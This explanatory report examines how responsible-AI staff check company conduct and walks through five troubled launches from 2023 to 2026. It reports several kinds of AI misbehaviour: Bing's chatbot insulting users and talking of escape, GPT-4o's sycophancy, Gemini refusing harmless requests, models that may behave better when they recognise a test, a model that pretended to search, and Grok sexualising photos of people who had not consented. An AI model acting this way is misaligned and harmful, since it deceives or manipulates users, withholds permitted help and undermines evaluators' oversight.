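Employees can expose a problem themselves by leaking documents, or by resigning and explaining why. There is much less evidence about whether this works than about whether ordinary press coverage does. None of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned employee activism as having influenced their company. This is weak evidence that activism doesn't work, since the researchers asked a small group about what had worked in the past, and managers may be reluctant to credit protest.

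A leak can reveal facts that a company would never volunteer. The internal documents behind NPR's report on Meta's automated risk reviews let outsiders question the company's public defence, although Meta went ahead with the change.

An employee who leaks to the press takes most of the risk. They can lose their job and face legal action for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and whistleblower law protects only some disclosures. Similar work may also be hard to find, because few such teams exist and a prospective employer may fear another leak. A well-known machine-learning researcher with several job offers can take these risks much more easily than a contractor on an ethics team.

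A leak may also harm the rest of the leaker's team. Responsible-AI teams depend on product teams for release dates, documents and access to unfinished products. One of Wang's interviewees described winning over resistant colleagues by being thoughtful and reliable over a long period. After a leak, product teams are likely to share less with everyone on the responsible-AI team, including people who weren't involved.

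A public resignation avoids some of these problems. The person can criticise the company's direction without disclosing documents, and giving up a good salary makes the criticism more believable. But a resignation without details is easy to dismiss as a personal dispute, and the company loses someone who might have argued against the next bad decision. Many of Wang's interviewees said that the way other companies treated their own teams had helped them, so the main effect of a resignation may be on competitors. That could help the field without helping users of the product that prompted the resignation.

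For most employees, leaking makes sense only as a last resort, when the harm is serious, internal escalation has failed, and the information is specific enough for outsiders to check. Leaking is also more likely to help before a launch than after. Resigning needs less justification, because people are entitled to leave a job they object to, but it is not a reliable way to change the product.

### Reputation as a market check

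One reply to all this is that reputation is a legitimate check on companies. Customers are entitled to stop using a product they object to, and the press gives them the information to do so. This check can punish legal conduct, and it can work within days, whereas legislation takes years. It also gives the public a say, which matters because a responsible-AI team is small and unelected and may be wrong about which harms people care about. A bank employee told Wang and colleagues that customers would trust a bank less if it damaged its brand, and it's hard to see why a bank shouldn't respond to that.

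The argument that a fault will hurt the company's reputation is weaker when the fault is unlikely to become public. Suppose a hidden fault costs users $20 million, and exposure would cost the company $30 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is only 10 per cent, the company's expected loss is $3 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 million on a fix, even though the fix would save users $20 million. The fix would pay for itself only if the chance of exposure were above one in six. The same company may rush to correct a harmless but funny mistake because it is certain to spread online.

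Even public harms don't always become a cost to the company. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved reported to investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers checked whether each company had mentioned the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

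Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second.

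Some of the gaps are closing. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups of people or society, it fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. Responsible-AI staff can cite these disclosures when they argue about those harms, because their own company has now told investors that the risk matters. The undisclosed share was still 96 per cent, however, for disinformation and other harms to society from 2024 to 2026.

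A filing is only an indirect sign of what executives worry about. The study didn't measure what incidents cost the companies, and a general warning about AI can satisfy lawyers without affecting any product. Only 1 per cent of incidents led a company to revise its disclosures to mention the specific technology, product or harm. But all 1,901 incidents were already in public databases, so a lack of publicity can't explain why companies left out so many types of harm.

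Reputation works best as a check on failures that are easy to see and that anger a company's own customers. It does much less for people who cannot hurt the company financially. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to apply that financial pressure through fines. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can already fine online services up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

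## What a team can still change after release

Press coverage, fines and most lawsuits come after a product is in use. By then a responsible-AI team has missed its best chance to change the design, but it can see for the first time how the product behaves with real users. It can still ask for a filter or new instructions for the model, or try to persuade the product's owner to withdraw a feature. How much of this works depends on what the company released and to whom.

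### Why release reveals harms that testing missed

Safety tests can miss rare failures because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed language models handle billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong et al., *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n.

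To see why, suppose a product fails on a fraction p of requests. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

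A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03 per cent. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures daily. To lower that maximum to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million passes in a row. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't tell from these results.

Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, which matters a lot for fairness. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests were in Welsh, the failure rate for Welsh speakers could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, even though none of the tests failed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and how long it followed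 its patients. Both questions also apply to AI. If an automated grader detects only half of all failures, the upper bound for the full set of tests doubles to 0.06 per cent. A test that lasts one conversation would miss a dependence that takes months to develop.

The rule also assumes the tests resemble real use. Suppose 5 per cent of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the product fails on 1 per cent of those. That alone produces 5,000 failures a day, above the supposed maximum of 3,000.

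To measure how far its tests differ from real use, OpenAI asked a model to judge whether transcripts came from a test or an ordinary conversation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). In every group of tests, the model classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts as tests, but it classified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations that way. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, although being able to recognise one doesn't prove that it does.

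Williams and colleagues tried to make testing more realistic. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

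The simulation was less good at predicting how often each problem would occur. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual figure was 35.2. They expected 10.6 replies per 100,000 to raise concerns about emotional reliance and found 32.1. They blame most of the largest errors on differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably still not appear in a simulation of one million.

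Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a small set of prompts. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the hundredth attempt, so they estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. They then measure how the highest probabilities rise as they add prompts, and extend that trend to larger sets. Forecasts from 900 prompts about a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. That is accurate enough to help a team decide where to test further, but a team that expects 30 failures could still get 300.

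### Handling an incident

A cooking assistant might sometimes suggest a dish with nuts to a user who has mentioned a nut allergy. Someone then has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, reproduce it, choose a fix, check that the fix works and record what happened.

Two studies of incidents at Microsoft give figures for parts of this process, though they mostly cover outages and slow service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest, but 11 per cent of their alarms for generative-AI services were false, compared with 3.8 per cent for other services. Many of the AI services were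 still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study with seemingly better results, found that monitors detected about 74 per cent of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025. But 74 per cent of the incidents also produced a standard server error, which software can easily count. When the cooking assistant recommends satay to someone with a nut allergy, the server records a successful request. In the older study, users often had to report bad output themselves.

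A responsible-AI team needs its own ways of noticing harm, such as a button for reporting bad answers and automated graders that check a sample of conversations. Single reports can look like isolated mistakes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling reports over time to reveal patterns that no individual user could see. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found few established methods for this kind of monitoring and no settled answer on who should do it or how often.

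Next, someone sorts the reports by severity. One interviewee in *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), a risk and compliance lead, classifies reported failures this way. The number of complaints is a poor guide to severity, because three reports of allergic reactions to a soup matter more than 3,000 complaints that it is bland. A serious failure wrongly classified as minor may go unaddressed for a long time. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because they often sat untouched. They also found that 14.3 per cent of human reports went to the wrong team and needed reassignment, compared with about 9 per cent of automated ones.

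Agreeing on roles in advance saves time at this stage. In 2025, Microsoft wrote incident playbooks on 13 topics, setting out how departments should respond together. Its security response centre handled over 11,000 submissions that year, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of ordinary harms, such as biased answers.

Reproducing a fault is harder for generative AI than for most software because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt fails one time in 50, a tester who tries it 30 times has a 55 per cent chance of never seeing the failure. The tester also needs the earlier conversation, the model version and any standing instructions, and privacy rules may restrict access to the conversation. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because strange output can come from a code error, a wrong setting, misuse or, as Chen and colleagues found, a faulty chip. In the cooking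 assistant, the tester might discover that the model stops accounting for allergies after about 20 messages.

Engineers usually limit the damage first and repair the cause later. Code errors caused 21.5 per cent of the severe incidents in the older Microsoft study, but engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent of incidents by changing code. In the newer study, they only monitored the incident in 48 per cent of cases, mainly because the fault was temporary. A model's failure to take allergies into account won't go away by itself. Even for service faults, a quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours.

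Checking a fix carefully takes more tests than people tend to expect. If the assistant used to fail once in 1,000 requests, then by the rule of three the team needs 3,000 tests without a failure just to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 30,000 to show a tenfold improvement. The team needs far fewer tests if the tester has found conversations in which the assistant fails one time in five. For those, 300 attempts without a failure are enough to show that the rate there is now below 1 per cent. A smaller set of ordinary requests can then show whether the fix has broken anything else.

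Finally, the team records the incident and adds the failed conversations to its tests for the next release. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly keep internal databases of user-reported incidents, although it is often unclear who is responsible for documenting them. A compliance lead in *Who Does What in AI Auditing* tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports, which makes unfinished repairs harder to forget. The law also sets reporting deadlines for a few very serious incidents.

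### Comparing the fixes

The table compares six fixes for the cooking assistant. The times are rough estimates for a company that prepared for the problem, for example by building a switch for each feature.

| Fix | In the cooking assistant | Speed | Main side effect | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block recipes that contain an allergen the user has mentioned | Hours to days | Blocks some safe recipes | Product team |
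| Usage limit | End conversations after 15 messages | Hours | Inconveniences everyone who has long conversations | Product team, and sales staff if contracts promise more |
| Changed instructions | Tell the model to check for allergies before each recipe | Hours to days | May change other answers, and the model may not always obey | Product team |
| Retraining | Train the model on long conversations that mention allergies early | Weeks to months | May make other behaviour worse | The model's developer, possibly another company |
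| Feature removal | Switch off recipe suggestions | Minutes to hours | Users lose the whole feature | Product owner, often with an executive |
| Rollback | Restore last month's version | Minutes to hours | Brings back the old version's faults | Product owner and the engineers who run the service |

A sensible team would probably combine these measures. It could limit conversations on the first day, add a filter and new instructions later that week, and ask for retraining in the next version. Removing the feature is the safest immediate response if people have already been hurt.

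Rollback works best when a recent change caused the fault and the old version was clearly safer. Microsoft's engineers used it in 15.2 per cent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. With language models, the older version is often better in some ways and worse in others. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful replies rose from 17.8 to 39 per 100,000, while replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. If the model caused both changes, going back to GPT-5.2 would have reduced hateful replies but increased help with violent wrongdoing.

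The responsible-AI team is not in the right-hand column of the table, so it needs someone else's agreement for every fix. A company can reduce this problem by granting permission in advance, just as on-call engineers can often restart a failing server without asking an executive. For example, it could let the team switch off a feature for 24 hours if the team confirms a harm on an agreed list. The product owner would then have to make the case for switching the feature back on.

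Any fix can stop working, because products keep changing after launch. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical problem varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Changes in the model's instructions and in users' requests may both contribute. A team that checks a filter only in its first week could easily miss a later failure.

### What a company cannot take back

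All six fixes require control over the system that people are using. A company gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can still publish a safer model and ask hosting sites to delete the faulty one, but it can't update copies that people have already downloaded or stop them from removing safeguards. The system message that made Phi-4 Multimodal safer, for example, is optional for anyone who runs their own copy. Testing before release therefore matters far more for a model with open weights than for one that stays on the company's servers.

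Fixing a fault also doesn't undo the harm its output has already caused. A company can delete a fake nude image from its own service, but not from the phones of everyone who saved it. Someone may already have followed bad medical advice. Agents can take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. Microsoft now offers customers controls that require approval before an agent does something sensitive or irreversible. Requiring approval is a better safeguard than rollback, because restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't recover a deleted file.

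Withdrawing a model can also break products that customers have built on it. A hospital may have spent months testing its own software with one version, and a sudden replacement could introduce new errors. If the developer keeps the old version running to avoid this, the fault remains. Sometimes the developer can't make the repair itself. In 10 per cent of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues studied, the fix came from outside, for instance when customers changed their prompts or moved to a more stable model.

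Users' attachment makes some features hard to remove even when the company has full control. A person who talks to a companion chatbot every night may experience a change in its personality as a loss, and the people most at risk from dependence are likely to be hurt most by a sudden withdrawal. Users may also campaign to get the old version back, which gives the product team a strong argument against the fix. Advance notice and a gradual change would make the loss easier to bear, but they leave the harmful version running for longer. Such a feature is much easier to limit while few people depend on it. Replies that raised concerns about emotional reliance went from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, so a company that wants to act early needs to track this rate from the first days of a release.

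### Shipping with known faults

"Release and review" means shipping a product with known faults and learning from how people use it. Its defenders can point out that every AI product has faults and that waiting for a perfect one would deprive users of something valuable. By the rule of three, even a very cautious company can't find all the rare failures in advance. Real use also improves later tests, because a company that never released anything would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as public collections of chats. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 when based on an older public collection.

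This is a good argument for releasing products that may have unknown faults, but it is much weaker for known ones. If testers have already found that the cooking assistant forgets allergies, the company doesn't need the public to discover it again. Release could still show how often the fault occurs and whether anyone is hurt, but users would be taking that risk for the company's benefit, usually without being told. Anyone else eating the meal would share the risk without having agreed even to use the product.

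The review may also never happen. Staff interviewed in 2023 described companies that gave known faults low priority until the press reported them. After launch, the product team has new targets, some users like the feature, and removing it costs revenue the company already expects.

Staged release answers some of these objections by letting a company learn from far fewer failures. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000, and the product would receive 10 million requests a day at full release. A first stage with 1 per cent of the traffic handles 300,000 requests in three days. The rule of three, applied in reverse, gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in that time. The first stage would produce about three failures on average, compared with about 300 for a full release over the same three days.

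These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one in ten, the first stage has to last 30 days to give the same chance of detection, and about 30 failures will occur in that time. Early users may also differ from later ones. Adults who volunteer for a preview won't reveal much about how lonely teenagers will use a chatbot. A three-day stage is also far too short to show whether users become dependent on it.

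Shipping with a known fault is defensible when the harm is minor and reversible, the early users know about the fault, and the company can detect it and withdraw the product quickly. The company should also write down beforehand what result would stop the expansion and who can order the stop. Otherwise a product team under pressure can decide that each bad result is acceptable after seeing it. A staged release doesn't justify running an experiment in which a single failure could kill someone, or releasing open weights with a serious known fault, because the first download may be irreversible. A cooking assistant that forgets a user dislikes coriander could reasonably go to 1 per cent of customers with a warning, but one that forgets nut allergies should stay in testing or launch without recipes.

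## What happened in five prominent launches

Five launches between 2023 and 2026 went wrong so publicly that outsiders can partly reconstruct the decisions behind them. In at least four, someone had seen signs of trouble beforehand. OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem, and Microsoft and Google gave shorter explanations. Most of what outsiders know about Meta and xAI comes from journalists and court documents.

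### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days it was arguing with users and insulting them. In a long conversation with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and declared its love for him (Mollman, *You are irrelevant and doomed*, 2023).

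On 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of updates for early users, that Bing could become repetitive or reply in an unintended tone after 15 or more questions. The company was considering a tool that would let users start afresh. On 17 February, it limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft credited users' feedback, and other strange conversations were circulating by then, so the column wasn't the only cause. But publicity probably contributed to the shift from a proposed optional reset to a compulsory limit in two days.

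Microsoft could limit the length of Bing conversations quickly because this didn't require changing the model, but the limit was crude. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But at a million conversations a day, 1 per cent would be 10,000, and very long conversations are the most likely to go wrong. They would barely affect an overall measure of satisfaction, such as the share of feedback on Bing's AI answers that was a thumbs-up, which was 71 per cent in the first week.

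At least one user had complained of similar behaviour before the launch. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those Roose and others received three months later. According to Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the complaint, the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. There is no public evidence of whether the complaint reached the people preparing the launch.

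Microsoft did test the chatbot. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them, Semafor reported. Microsoft (2023) later told the British government that experts had red-teamed the chatbot over numerous rounds before the preview, and that other testers had used it as ordinary people would.

Executives argued that more of this would not have helped. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable defence for rare failures, but it's hard to accept for this one,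 because any employee can hold a conversation of 15 questions. Microsoft could more plausibly have said that it didn't expect people to chat with a search engine for two hours, as a few early users did.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, had also warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training, according to a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that relied on anonymous sources. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* both summarise the investigation. OpenAI could recommend a delay, but Microsoft owned the product and went ahead.

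Microsoft raised Bing's limit on conversation length to six turns on 21 February 2023 and to 30 by June. In October, it still listed a cap among Bing's safeguards.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases like this one. According to Microsoft, they set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. A model that crossed agreed capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had tested for them. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product. Microsoft's account doesn't cover who sat on the board or whether either company could overrule it.

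Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* report, carried by the NZ Herald, that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was a 2022 test in India of the new Bing, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. When the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, it did nothing to stop the wider release.

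Microsoft initially denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. He later told the *Times* that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. His mention of a "predecessor" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, unless the board had changed its name or form.

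It is still unclear which model wrote the replies Gupta posted. Microsoft described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. According to GeekWire, Microsoft confirmed to users in March 2023 that the public preview had run on an early version of GPT-4 from the start. If Gupta was talking to an older model, the complaint was a warning about this kind of product but not about the model Microsoft released.

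*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. By this account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. It adds that Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

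In May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, but she was under oath.

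If the review board approved only one of three enhancements, it wasn't approving requests automatically. A more basic problem was that a company could apparently start a test without asking the review board, and OpenAI's directors could be misinformed about what it had decided. A company can fairly easily reduce the risk of misinformed directors by having the reviewers report their decisions to them directly.

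### Google's Gemini image generator, February 2024

Google's failure a year later came from an attempt to reduce bias. Image generators often draw a doctor or chief executive as a white man unless the user asks for someone else. On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, which it had tuned so that a request for football players, for example, would produce a range of people. About three weeks later, users began to post Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian people in German military uniforms from 1943. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, within about two days of the users' posts spreading widely.

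Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google's tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

A test that measures only the harm a mitigation is meant to reduce can miss faults that the mitigation causes. Suppose testers request 1,000 pictures of doctors, teachers and footballers, and the share showing white men falls from 80 to 35 per cent. The team records a success, but none of the requests specifies a period, place or ethnicity, so the test can't show that the system also adds variety where the user has ruled it out. The testers would need a second set of requests with a specific right answer, such as pictures of the signers of the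 American Declaration of Independence.

The public record doesn't show whether anyone at Google saw the historical pictures before launch, or who approved the feature. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on inadequate testing. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable", and promised better launch processes and more red-teaming. He was in effect admitting that the release review hadn't been good enough, but he didn't say which step had failed.

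Google had strong reasons to act quickly. Prominent conservatives, including Musk, accused it of bias against white people, and the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4 per cent on the Monday after the pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late February that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but Google didn't bring it back until the end of August. The restored feature used a new image model and was at first available only to paying users.

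One likely reason for the delay is that Google had no safe version to return to. If engineers had removed the tuning, Gemini would presumably have gone back to drawing most doctors as white men. They needed a system that could distinguish an open request from a specific one, and they had to test it on both kinds.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model excessively flattering. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. In one widely shared reply, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI had an earlier version it could restore.

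OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the most useful company account of the five. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, so the company had to weigh the good results against the testers' impressions. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

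The warning may have been clearer than the post-mortem suggests. The post-mortem said the testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, but the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the update too eager to validate users, and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The *Times* also reported that the update had done well partly because users who received it were more likely to come back.

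The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how adding user ratings to a model's training reward can favour flattery. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main reward counts, training favours the honest answer. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 6.8 (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) and the flattering one 6.9 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9), so training slightly favours flattery. Any weight above about 29 per cent has this effect. An A/B test that measures which version users prefer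 won't catch the problem, because it rewards the same flattery. The testers were one of the few sources of evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. It watched users' feedback and its own data over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable.

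The people who made the launch decision could have stopped the update, but OpenAI didn't name them. The testers could only advise. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative. In 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor. That decision is consistent with the promise to block launches, although other pressures also contributed.

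The rollback fixed the fault that had made the news, but a milder form of the problem persisted in the version of GPT-4o that it brought back. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 that month, many users protested, and OpenAI restored access for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost ten months after the rollback.

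### Meta's chatbot content rules, August 2025

At Meta, the problem was in the written rules. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes an internal document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot replies were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's products. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information with a disclaimer.

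Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist. This makes the case very different from disputes in which a product team ignores an ethics specialist. The public record doesn't show whether the reviewers read the examples and accepted them, or whether each department checked its own part of a very long document and assumed that somebody else had checked the rest.

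Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent its questions in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, even though several departments had approved the rules. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to share the new version, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted rules.

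Meta had received earlier warnings. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to teenagers. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative but restricted some of the behaviour. In January 2026, internal documents became public in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. According to Reuters, they showed that child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbot companions. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture.

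If the message is accurate, Zuckerberg, not the safety staff, had the power to settle the question. But the message is a second-hand account of his decision, and parental controls are separate from the content rules. No public document shows that he read or approved the passages about children.

Meta had deleted a few passages within days, and it made larger changes as the pressure continued. A US senator opened an investigation the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety later that month. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. It announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, five months after the report, it said it would suspend access to its AI characters for teenagers, the people most at risk, until a new version was ready.

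### xAI's Grok image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company, Musk's xAI. Users soon asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in tiny bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman herself, and some of the pictures showed children.

In ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 public requests for Grok to put people in bikinis and found that Grok had fully complied with at least 21. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The researchers didn't establish how many images showed real people who hadn't consented, so the total isn't a count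 of victims.

xAI had good reason to expect this. In August 2025, it had released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at the Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Nobody needed a sophisticated red team to predict what would happen when the company put a similar tool next to every photograph on a social network.

It is unclear whether anyone at xAI reviewed the editing feature before release. CNN reported in January that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. The report relied on an anonymous source for Musk's views, and it doesn't show that he overruled a specific objection. But he controlled both xAI and the platform that distributed Grok's output, so no outside partner could have delayed the launch.

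xAI's first restriction did little for the victims. On 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, while other users could still edit pictures elsewhere in the service. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

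By then, several governments had acted. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The stricter limits came within days of the first of these steps, after nearly two weeks of press coverage alone had produced only the subscription rule. The timing suggests that the threat of a ban or a fine mattered more than embarrassment, though their effects are hard to separate. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect in December 2026, too late to influence the launch.

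The restrictions only partly worked. In early February, Reuters published a test in which nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning it that the person hadn't consented. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. X's public account had stopped posting such pictures by then, so the restrictions had made the abuse less visible, but Grok could still produce the images.

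### Comparing the five launches

| Launch | Warning before release | Who could have stopped it | What prompted the change | Time to first change | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
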